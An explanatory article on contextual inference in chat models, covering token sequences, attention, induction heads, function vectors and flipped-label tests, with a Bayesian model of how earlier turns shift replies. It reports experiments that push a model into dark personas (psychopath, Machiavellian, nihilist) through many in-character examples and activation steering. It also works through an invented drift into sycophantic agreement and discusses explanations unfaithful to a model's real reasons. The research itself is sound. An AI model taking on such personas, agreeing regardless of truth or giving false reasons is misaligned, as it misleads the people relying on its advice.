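# Contextual inference in large language models: how conversation history shapes replies, and how to tell whether the result is rational

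## How a chat model reads a conversation

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A chat model is a large language model trained further to answer as an assistant. It writes each reply from its context, which is all the text available to it at that point: the instructions a company places at the top (the system prompt), the earlier messages, any documents or search results, and whatever the model has written so far. Contextual inference means drawing conclusions from that text rather than recalling information stored during training. Researchers disagree about how much of it counts as reasoning. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe one camp that credits the models with human-like capacities and another that attributes their performance to memorisation and shallow pattern matching.

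In an invented but ordinary exchange, a user writes that the potted fig in her north-facing study is dropping yellow leaves. The model replies that overwatering is the most likely cause and suggests checking the soil, then the roots, then the light. The user reports that the soil is bone dry two inches down. The model replies that overwatering is now unlikely and that drought fits better, suggests sliding the plant out to look at the roots, and adds that a north-facing room will slow the recovery.

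If a gardener had written that second reply, it would show that they remembered the study faces north, had changed their mind from overwatering to drought, and were partway through a plan, with the soil done and the roots next. Engineers can describe step by step how a chat model produces such a reply. Their description doesn't settle whether the model reasoned, but it narrows the possible answers.

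### One sequence of tokens

Before a conversation reaches the network, software joins its messages into a single string and cuts the string into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Special tokens, or role tags, mark where each message begins, whose it is and where it ends. PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* gives the layout of one common format: an opening marker, the word "system", "user" or "assistant", the text, and a closing marker. Just before the second reply about the fig, the sequence holds the system prompt, the message about the leaves, the answer about overwatering, the report of dry soil, and the opening of an assistant message with nothing after it.

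Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, warns that without that dangling opening a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. On this account, chat models continue a sequence of tokens, as all such models do, and the tags are conventions they learn in training. Two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, use different tags, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. OpenAI (2025), which documents the format of the company's downloadable gpt-oss models, lists five roles and ranks them in this order for cases where instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The models have to learn this ranking in training because nothing in the string enforces it.

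The assistant's earlier turns are also just text. A developer can write the first words of a reply and have the model continue, or fill the history with assistant messages that another model wrote. The model keeps no separate record of what it produced, so experimenters can insert statements it never made into its history.

### One token at a time

Given the sequence, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Overwatering is now" it might give 0.6 to "unlikely", 0.2 to "less" and 0.01 to "certain" (the numbers are made up). Software picks one token, appends it and feeds the longer sequence back in, until a special stop token comes up. The probability of a whole reply of *n* tokens is the product of the steps:

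$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{context}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Millière and Buckner describe text generation as a loop that appends the most probable token each time. Chat services more often adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens them, and then pick a token at random according to the result. The same context can therefore yield different replies, and a single transcript shows only one of them. Finding out what a model tends to do requires sampling many replies or reading the probabilities directly.

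Each token drawn becomes part of the context for the next, so a chance draw early in a reply can look like a considered position by the end. If the model draws "unlikely", the rest of the paragraph has to follow from that word, and the model will supply reasons for it. The model might well have supplied reasons for "certain" if it had drawn that word instead, even if the chance of doing so was only one in a hundred.

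### Attention

Inside the network each token starts as a generic list of numbers, a vector, which successive layers refine in the light of the other tokens. Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. At each layer, every position computes three further vectors from its current state. Its query describes, roughly, what information would be useful at that point; its key describes what the position has to offer; its value carries the content. The layer compares a position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

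$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here **q**, **k** and **v** are the query, key and value vectors, *d* is the length of a key, and **o** is what the position takes in. Suppose there were only three earlier tokens, and the position after "Overwatering is now" scored 2 against "dry", 1 against "overwatering" and 0 against "fig". The weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two-thirds of the incoming information would come from "dry". A real model runs many such operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. One head may link a verb to its subject, and another a pronoun to its noun. Some heads copy earlier passages or pick up a task from examples, and the next section covers these. The final vector at the last position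 determines the probabilities for the next token.

Comparing every position with every earlier one takes much more computation as the text grows, and many recent models do it in only some of their layers. *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (2026) describes the usual mixture as local windows for nearby text, running summaries for long text, and a few full-attention layers to carry information over long distances. The running summary, which *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) calls linear attention, compresses the whole history into a state of fixed size. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 as models that use full attention in only a minority of layers, and Raschka, in *Attention mechanism distribution*, counts 15 models that combine attention with linear-attention layers.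 In such models, later positions can look up a distant detail, such as which way the study faces, directly in only a few layers, so the detail may not be equally easy to use everywhere in the context.

### What survives between turns

Nothing in the network changes between the two replies, because training fixed its weights, the numbers that determine all these computations. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, calls each request "independent and stateless", and the University of Cambridge's *Keeping track of information* gives programmers the same warning. The developer's program or the provider's server therefore has to supply the history again at every turn. The second reply mentions the north-facing study because those words are in the sequence that the model is continuing.

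Services avoid repeating the computation for earlier text. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so new text cannot change the keys and values of old text. A server can therefore store them and compute only those of the new tokens. This cache saves time and money, but it gives the model no memory of anything beyond the text. Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that cached text still counts toward the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. In mid-2026 that was a million tokens for the larger Claude models and 200,000 for some others. Anthropic adds that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

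When a conversation outgrows the context window, the chat application may drop the oldest messages first or replace them with a summary. OpenAI's developer service replaces them with an encrypted item that OpenAI says is not meant for people to interpret. If the fig conversation ran to hundreds of messages and the model then asked which way the study faced, the cause might be a deletion that the user could not see. In that case, the lapse would not be evidence about the model's reasoning.

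A model's context can also include text that the user doesn't see. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations as well as the details it was asked to save. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and states that the sources displayed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it. A remark that looks like a good guess about the user may therefore come from information retrieved from these sources. Anthropic's servers also insert a running count of the remaining tokens into the context of some Claude models.

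Chains of thought widen the gap. These are the intermediate texts that reasoning models write before they answer, and providers differ over what happens to them at the next turn:

| Model | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Dropped after a final answer; kept while the model is using tools |
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Left out by default |
| GPT-5.6 | Put back by default, where available |
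| Claude Opus from 4.5, Claude Sonnet from 4.6 | Kept by default |
| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models | Removed |

Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that the template for Qwen-3, an open model from Alibaba, keeps the reasoning that comes after the user's latest message and removes all earlier reasoning. Reasoning can also be lost when a developer edits earlier messages. On Anthropic's newest models, such an edit causes an error unless the developer has chosen to drop the reasoning that followed the edited messages, in which case the model answers without it, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. So if the user asks why the model first suspected overwatering, the passage in which it compared the causes may no longer be in its context, which complicates the tests for lasting commitments.

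The chat window is a poor record of what the model received. A tester can print the exact sequence, including the tags, when the model is open. With a commercial model, even the developer cannot read everything, because OpenAI and Anthropic return the reasoning only in encrypted form. OpenAI offers a summary in its place.

### Three stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses the most text. The network predicts each next token in trillions of words of web pages, books, articles and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the user's first message about the fig, a base model might answer it, or it might add a post from a second gardener with the same complaint, because forum pages often continue that way.

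Assistant training turns this network into a chat model. To make helpful, honest and harmless answers more probable, developers train the network further on example prompts with good responses, laid out with the role tags, and then on human rankings of responses. If the people ranking the responses prefer an assistant that accepts correction gracefully, the model becomes more likely to do so, whether or not the user is right.

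Reasoning models get further training to write a long chain of thought before the answer, usually through rewards for chains that end in a correct result. According to OpenAI, these chains run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. One pass through the layers allows a limited number of computational steps, but writing lets the model use the output of one step as the input to the next. Millière and Buckner cite proofs that this extends the class of problems a model can solve. A section below discusses whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

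The argument that the model cannot have reasoned about the fig because it "only predicts the next token" is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the later stages of training, which optimise for more than prediction, and treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. A sensible reply doesn't prove that the model reasoned either, since a model can get the right answer for the wrong reasons, as they also stress.

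### Three explanations for one reply

Under the most modest explanation, pattern completion, the model continues a pattern in the text whether or not it is relevant to the fig. Human writing contains many exchanges in which someone raises a difficulty and the adviser backs down, and many lists in which the second item follows the pattern of the first. A model that had learned only these patterns could have produced the reply about drought, but it should also back down when an objection contains no evidence. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a model continued a pattern that no longer applied. A user had code for UMAP, a method of drawing complex data as a map, and then asked for a different method, t-SNE. When the model's earlier answer was in the context, it carried over a setting that belonged to UMAP and introduced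 a bug, though it wrote correct code without that answer.

Inference from evidence is more demanding, because the model has to compare how likely the evidence is under each possible cause. If a user reports that a dying fig's soil is bone-dry, the model should shift towards drought and away from overwatering, since dry soil is expected under drought and improbable under overwatering. The size of the shift should depend on that difference, not on how firmly the user states the report. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from the philosopher Shea between transitions that depend on particular content, as when "Curiosity killed the" calls up "cat", and transitions that apply the same procedure whatever the content, as a rule of logic does. A model that infers in the second way should handle an unfamiliar or invented plant as well as it handles a fig.

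A model plans if something it has not yet written shapes the words that lead up to it. The fig exchange is weak evidence of this, because the first reply already listed soil, roots and light in order, and the model could have taken the next item from that list. The evidence would be stronger if the model had proposed checking the soil first because the result would settle whether the roots needed checking. A model can also keep track of a situation without planning. Millière and Buckner discuss Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello from transcripts of moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to flip a square, its next move changed to suit the new board. Millière and Buckner report no evidence that the network plays out future moves, though a similar network for chess does appear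 to look several moves ahead.

These explanations can hold at once, to different degrees. Millière and Buckner cite work by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which language models formed a circuit for syllogisms that worked regardless of subject matter, but conflicting world knowledge stored elsewhere in the same network could override it. To find out how much each process contributed to the reply about the fig, a researcher could change the conversation. They could keep the user's objection but remove the dry soil, replace the fig with a plant that does not exist, or delete the list from the first reply and see whether the roots still come next.

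## How earlier text changes the next reply

Editing the fig conversation would change the second reply without changing any of the model's weights. Researchers use the term in-context learning for a change in a model's behaviour that comes only from the text in its context. Most experiments on it use lists of examples instead of conversations. A prompt might give four film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth for the model to label. Lists are convenient because a researcher can count, shuffle or falsify the examples and see how this affects the answer.

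Researchers explain the effect at two levels. Some study circuits and identify the attention heads that carry information from the earlier text to the next token. Others treat the text as evidence and calculate how far a given number of examples should change the beliefs of a reasoner who starts from given assumptions. Both explanations can be right about the same reply, because describing what a system computes doesn't specify how its parts compute it.

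### Copying from earlier text

Suppose the user had also mentioned that her fig came from a nursery called Larkin Tove, and that several hundred words later the model has just written "Larkin". It is unlikely that any training text contains that name, yet the model will almost certainly write "Tove" next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two attention heads in different layers can do this together. If each name is a single token, the steps are these:

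1. While the network processes the user's message, a head in an early layer copies information from each token to the token after it. The position of "Tove" now holds a record that "Larkin" came just before.
2. At the newly written "Larkin", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches any key recording "Larkin came just before". The best match is the position of "Tove", so most of the head's attention goes there.
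3. The value at that position carries the identity of the token, and the head raises the score of "Tove" as the next word.

The head in the later layer is the induction head. It applies the rule that if A was followed by B earlier, B will follow A again, whatever A and B are. To find such heads, researchers feed a network a string of random tokens, so that ordinary knowledge of language is no help, and then repeat the string. During the repeat, they measure how much of each head's attention falls on the token that followed the current one the first time.

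Olsson and colleagues also proposed that a looser version of the same circuit, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, accounts for most in-context learning in large models. In the networks they trained, induction heads formed early and abruptly, just as the networks became much better at using context. Disabling the heads in small networks removed much of that ability. For large models they had only correlations, and they called the case preliminary and indirect.

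Later experiments have confirmed the copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (mostly weights) reduced their predictions of invented token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse, while disabling the same number of other heads did little harm. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains how training produces the circuit in a simplified two-layer network. Movement along only three dimensions of the space of weights accounted for the circuit's appearance, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length.

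### A task in a single vector

A model can complete "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" with "Lima", which it can't have copied from the prompt because the word doesn't appear there. In 2023 two groups found that the model condenses such examples into an internal direction that represents the task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) describes this as compressing the examples into a single vector, after which the answer depends on that vector and the new question.

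Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, located the heads that carry the vector. They ran a model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Next they shuffled the answers so that the prompts no longer showed any task. They ran the model again, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The function vector for task *t* is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects, a set **A** that had only ten members in GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters:

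$$\mathbf{v}_t = \sum_{h \in \mathbf{A}} \bar{\mathbf{a}}_h^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector to the network's internal state, at the last token of a prompt with no examples, made the model perform the task. Across six tasks, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of the examples' benefit the vector restored. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary prose. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

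Adding the vector in the late layers had little effect. Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers further computation in later layers rather than performing the task by itself. On that reading, the list of capitals selects a procedure that the model acquired in training and adds no information about Peru.

### Which heads matter

By 2023, there were two candidate mechanisms for in-context learning, induction heads and function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads of each kind and tested the models on new questions after ten examples. Accuracy fell sharply without the function-vector heads. It also fell without the induction heads, but some heads score fairly high as both kinds. When they disabled only the induction heads that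 were not also function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did with random heads disabled.

The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues is largely about measurement. They scored a network by how much better it predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Names and phrases recur in long texts, so copying improves this score a great deal. Yin and Steinhardt found that in all but their smallest models, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for that score but much less for learning a task from examples.

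Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000, and many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads. They speculated that copying is a stepping stone to the more abstract skill. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of idea directly in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two networks, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one network, they excluded from the training signal every token that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair, which removed 31.7% of the tokens. That network's accuracy at repeating random strings was 66% lower.

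On 34 tasks that call for more than copying, such as naming capitals, the altered network did about as well as the ordinary one (19.5% correct against 20.6%). Some of those tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that shared an answer with the test question, the ordinary network fell to 15.1% and the altered network scored 22.1%. Part of the ordinary network's apparent learning was therefore copying an answer from the examples. The networks were small and weak, most results come from a single training run, and the altered network still developed some faint induction heads. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that strong copying has to come first.

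Work on function vectors suggests that a model forms a usable representation of its task just before each answer, rather than holding one throughout the prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors from different points in a list of questions and answers given to Google's Gemma 3 models. Only vectors taken from the colon just before an answer reliably made the model perform the task in another prompt. Vectors from most other points did almost nothing, although a simple classifier could identify the task from nearly any of them. Colon vectors taken after more examples worked better, so they do draw on evidence from the whole list.

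For counting how many of three words were fruits or colours, one vector restored less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave. When the prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector supported only the first. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector contains a weighted sum of the examples. For conversations, the findings of Li and colleagues suggest that information about what is going on stays available throughout, while the model forms the version that drives its answer when it needs it. An assistant that seems to have kept a task in mind for twenty turns may therefore have reconstructed it from the text at each turn. However, Li and colleagues used simple tasks with short answers, and they caution that naturalistic language may behave differently.

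### Recognising a task and learning a new one

A list of labelled film reviews can help a model label a new review in two ways. It can show that the task is to judge sentiment, which the model already knows how to do, or it can teach a rule connecting reviews to labels. Both lead to the same answer when the labels are correct, so researchers use incorrect labels to tell the two apart.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones. Across 12 models and up to 26 datasets, performance mostly fell by no more than five percentage points. It fell more when they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences (3 to 16 points in most set-ups) or the labels with random English words (5 to 16 points in models that chose a label directly). The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the models the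 set of possible answers, the sort of text to expect and the layout.

Flipped labels conflict with what the model knows, as random labels do, but they also give it another rule to follow. The researcher marks every good review "negative" and every bad one "positive", then scores the model's answers to new reviews against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples and relies on what it knows will score around 90%, while one that has learned the reversed rule will score around 10%. A score near 50% means that the model follows neither consistently.

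*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports a test of flipped labels on models from OpenAI and Google, with 16 examples of each label. Small models' accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it had mostly adopted the new rule. A companion test used the labels "foo" and "bar", which have no meaning that could conflict with the examples. Large models lost little accuracy in that test, while small ones lost a lot.

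Training on instructions, an early form of assistant training, made Google's PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. When the labels were flipped, the original PaLM's accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, which shows that it was following the flips. The instruction-trained versions never fell below chance because they relied more on the usual meanings of words. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training in which arbitrary symbols replace the labels. This restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although the training contained none.

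Small models still had trouble following examples with flipped labels in 2025. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labelled examples, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 92.5% of the sentences from one set of film reviews correctly. With flipped labels, it scored 47.4%, but fully reversing its answers would have lowered its score to about 7.5%. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also reports severe difficulty when "yes" and "no" were swapped in a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Training on the flipped task helped considerably.

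By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models in its flipped-label test learned the new association, including two with little more than a billion parameters that replace some or all of their attention with running summaries. The results need not conflict, because a learning curve that rises as examples accumulate shows that the examples have an effect, even if the model remains well short of a full reversal.

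The two kinds of help appear to depend on different heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) describes the division geometrically. Each possible next word corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal vectors, and the directions for "positive" and "negative" define a plane. Some heads push the final vector towards that plane, which makes both labels more probable than an unrelated word like "banana". Others turn the vector within the plane towards the correct label. Yang and colleagues found that induction heads mostly belong to the first group, which recognises the task. The top tenth of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for choosing the correct label, as heads picked at random would.

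A model can answer well after a list of examples without having learned the rule behind them. Similarly, if a user explains an unusual convention in conversation and the model's next answers are right, that may be because the usual convention would have given the same answers. Only cases where the two conventions give different answers can show which one the model is using.

### Earlier text as evidence

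Flipped labels set what a model brings from training against what the context shows. The Bayesian account puts both on one scale. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a model treats its context as evidence about a hidden concept, such as a topic, a task or a type of speaker, and predicts the next words accordingly. With *x* for the context, *y* for the reply and *c* for a concept:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

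The prior *p*(*c*) is the weight that a concept *c* has before the model reads anything. The likelihood *p*(*x* | *c*) is high if the context *x* is the kind of text that the concept would produce. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives the posterior *p*(*c* | *x*). The prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its posterior.

An invented example has two concepts: an ordinary assistant, which agrees with half of what the user says, and a yes-man, which agrees with everything. Training has made the yes-man rare, with a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The yes-man is twice as likely to agree as the ordinary assistant, so each reply that agrees doubles those odds. After seven such replies, the odds are 128 to 99, and the probability of the yes-man is 56%. The chance that the next reply agrees has then risen from 50.5% to 78% (0.56 × 1 + 0.44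 × 0.5).

Real models appear to count repeated evidence at a discount. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a paper first posted in 2025, proposed a formula for it. They compare a concept *c* with its absence *c′* after *N* examples that all fit *c*:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

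The left side is the logarithm of the odds after the examples. The first term on the right is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ sets how strong the evidence is, and α sets how much later examples are discounted. If α is zero, every example adds the same amount, as Bayes' rule requires when the examples are independent pieces of evidence. If α is above zero, each example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues included the discount because earlier measurements had shown that models' predictions improve by less and less as context grows, so they had reason to expect this departure from ideal reasoning.

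In the invented case, γ is the logarithm of 2. If α is 0.3, seven exchanges amount to only 7^0.7, or about 3.9, doublings of the odds. The odds of the yes-man reach about 15 to 99, a probability of 13% instead of the 56% that seven full doublings would give.

| Exchanges in which the assistant agreed | Probability of the yes-man, no discount | Probability of the yes-man, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
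| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 24% | 8% |
| 7 | 56% | 13% |
| 10 | 91% | 25% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 50% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 95% |

### Why behaviour can switch suddenly

In the undiscounted column, every exchange doubles the odds. The first doubling raises the probability by one percentage point and the seventh raises it by 17. By the fifteenth, the probability is already near 100% and barely changes. Plotted against the number of exchanges, it forms an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If this assistant holds steady for a while and then gives way, the last remark before the change had no more effect on the odds than the first.

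The prior decides when the change comes. Setting the log odds to zero, the point where both concepts are equally probable, gives the number of examples needed:

$$N^{*} = \left[\frac{-\log\big(p(c)/p(c')\big)}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With α at 0.3, the yes-man becomes more probable than the ordinary assistant after 15 exchanges if its prior is 1%, and after 27 if its prior is 0.1%. Making the prior ten times smaller less than doubles the number of exchanges needed. In either case, a tester who stopped after five exchanges would see little sign of a problem.

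Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on personas, the characters, with their views and habits, that a model's replies can express. Their main experiments used five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes life has no meaning. Assistant training makes all five improbable, so they have low priors in the formula. Each persona came with 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona's answer was "yes" to half of them and "no" to the rest, so a model could not match it just by agreeing. The researchers filled the context with up to 128 questions that the assistant had already answered in character, asked Llama 3.1 8B a new question, and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

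The probability of an answer in character rose along the predicted S-curve. Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activity while it processed the text, which they argue altered the prior directly. The vector was the difference between the model's average activity on two contrasting sets of examples. If the concept corresponds to a direction inside the network, steering of strength *m* should add a fixed amount, *am*, to the log odds regardless of the text. This should shift the whole S-curve towards fewer or more examples, and at moderate strengths it did. Very strong steering broke the pattern and left the answers at chance.

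The formula's predictions closely matched the actual probabilities, with an average correlation of 0.98 across the five personas, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation for the crossover point was 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues calculated these figures on steering strengths they had held out from fitting, but they had already fitted the formula, which has four adjustable constants, to the same persona at other strengths. The result shows that the formula interpolates well, but not whether it could predict results for a persona left out of the fitting.

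The correlations were 0.98 and 0.97 for two other models of similar size, and 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already express readily, such as an interest in science.

Bigelow and colleagues also ran a flipped-label test on financial news sentences with three labels. The formula fitted those results too, with a correlation of 0.96, and the model needed many more examples to adopt the flipped labels than to adopt a persona. This may explain why eight flipped examples moved the same Llama model only halfway in Krishna Kumar's test. Under the formula, eight examples would be too little evidence to overcome a strong prior. Researchers who claim that a model "cannot" override its prior knowledge should therefore report how many examples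 they tried.

### Ratings that follow a story

Conversations rarely push a model in only one direction, as lists of consistent examples do. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used short stories, where a later sentence can undo the effect of an earlier one. They stopped Llama 3.1 8B after each sentence and had it rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for six emotions, including happiness, sadness and fear. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability, instead of taking the most likely one. In one story, happiness falls when the hero tumbles into a hole, sadness rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reverse when he rescues them. The researchers call a sequence of such ratings a belief trajectory.

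Information about the story's mood was present in the model's internal activity before anyone asked for a rating. The researchers tested for this because the model could have worked out the mood only when asked to rate it. They gave the model the story alone and recorded its internal activity at the end of each sentence. From that activity, a simple linear formula predicted the ratings on unseen stories with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

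Steering changed the trajectories and had systematic side effects. For example, pushing the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distances between emotions closely matched those in people's ratings of emotion words, with a correlation of 0.93. When the researchers used six arbitrary concepts instead of emotions, the arrangement was less orderly.

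This extends the Bayesian account to ordinary prose, but less precisely. In the persona experiments, every example counted as one unit of evidence. Nobody knows how much evidence of sadness a fall into a hole provides, so the trajectories show that the ratings move in a sensible direction, but not whether they move by the right amount. The work covers one small model, and each rating applies to the whole story, not to what a particular character feels or knows.

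### What a good fit leaves open

An S-curve is weak evidence that a network computes Bayes' rule. When a model chooses between "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" is by construction an S-shaped function of the difference between the two scores. Any circuit that adds a little to one score for each matching example will produce the same curve, even if nothing in it represents a prior or a likelihood. For example, a set of attention heads that copied the style of earlier answers could produce it. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the network does the updating, and they note that their formula fits averages over many contexts better than single cases. Other tests, described in a later section, have found behaviour that no consistent Bayesian reasoner would show.

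Even if the network did apply Bayes' rule, its hypotheses might be about the text rather than the world. Pre-training rewards a network for predicting text, and knowing what kind of text it is reading is often more useful for that than knowing what is true. The findings of Min and colleagues suggest this, since their models gained more from the layout and the set of labels than from whether the labels were right. In the persona experiments, the hidden concept is a character, and inferring who is speaking does not establish whether the speaker is correct. It is therefore unclear whose rationality a test measures, a question the next section covers.

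In the fig conversation, "drought" is a likely next word both because dry soil points to it and because advisers in such exchanges tend to give in. The likely reply can differ from the true one if a developer fills the history with assistant messages full of botanical errors. A perfect Bayesian predictor of text would then infer that the adviser in this document is unreliable and give a higher probability to another error, even if it had all the information needed to diagnose the fig correctly.

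## Deciding what would count as rational, and in what

Before testing whether a model is rational, an assessor has to choose a standard for its answers and decide what to apply that standard to, which could be the network's weights, the persona it presents, or a single conversation. The choice of standard can change the verdict. For example, a model that repeats an adviser's botanical errors because the document so far makes further errors likely is predicting the text well, even though it gives the gardener bad advice. Whether it is rational depends on which of those tasks the assessor is judging.

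### Four standards

A model's answers are coherent when they agree with each other. If overwatering and drought are the only possible causes and the model puts overwatering at 70%, it should put drought at 30%. If it gave the same figures before and after the user reported dry soil, it would still be coherent, even though it had ignored the evidence.

A model can also update in proportion to the evidence and still be incoherent. Suppose that dry soil is eight times as likely under drought as under overwatering, and that the assessor asks about each cause in a separate conversation. Without a report of dry soil, the model puts overwatering at 80% and drought at 40%, which adds up to 120%. With the report, it gives 33% and 84%. Both changes follow Bayes' rule (odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 8, and odds of 2 to 3 become 16 to 3), but the total is still 117%.

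Means-end rationality depends on whether a system's actions serve its goal, given what it takes to be true. Suppose an agent that controls the watering is told to save the fig, treats overwatering as certain, and turns the water off. That is the right step given its goal and belief, even though the agent ignored the soil sensor's reading in forming that belief. Millière and Buckner cite Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select actions that help achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify. Butlin's standard for desires is stricter. They must form an integrated set that the system acquired through learning, whereas most such systems get their goals from their designers.

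The last standard is giving the reasons that produced the conclusion. If the user sounded annoyed, and her tone led the model away from a diagnosis of overwatering, then "the dry soil changed my assessment" is a false explanation, even though the answer is correct. An adviser who based every diagnosis on the phase of the moon, and admitted it, would meet this standard but fail the one on evidence.

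For a forecaster, coherence and updating matter most. People who budget or bet on its probabilities lose money when the figures don't add up or aren't updated when news arrives, and a good record over many questions can make up for a poor explanation. An adviser needs to respond to evidence and give its real reasons, because the user often knows things that the model doesn't, such as that she was away for a fortnight. She can correct a bad diagnosis only if she can see the reasons for it. An agent needs to choose actions that serve its goals, and its preferences must not be circular, or it may undo its own work. Its beliefs also need to follow the evidence, because acting effectively on a wrong diagnosis could kill the fig.

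### Weights, persona or conversation

One set of weights can serve many conversations at once, and the replies may have little in common. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a predictive network to the laws of physics, which have no aims but govern rocks and people with opposite aims alike. Janus called the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. Several simulacra can share a scene, and they can disappear when it changes. Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the model's own limit. On this view, a better predictor need not produce better reasoning, because the most likely continuation of a confused gardener's post is more confused writing.

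Shanahan and colleagues offered a related account in 2023. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) summarises it as the view that ChatGPT has no single fixed psychology and is a role-playing device that takes on different characters in different contexts.

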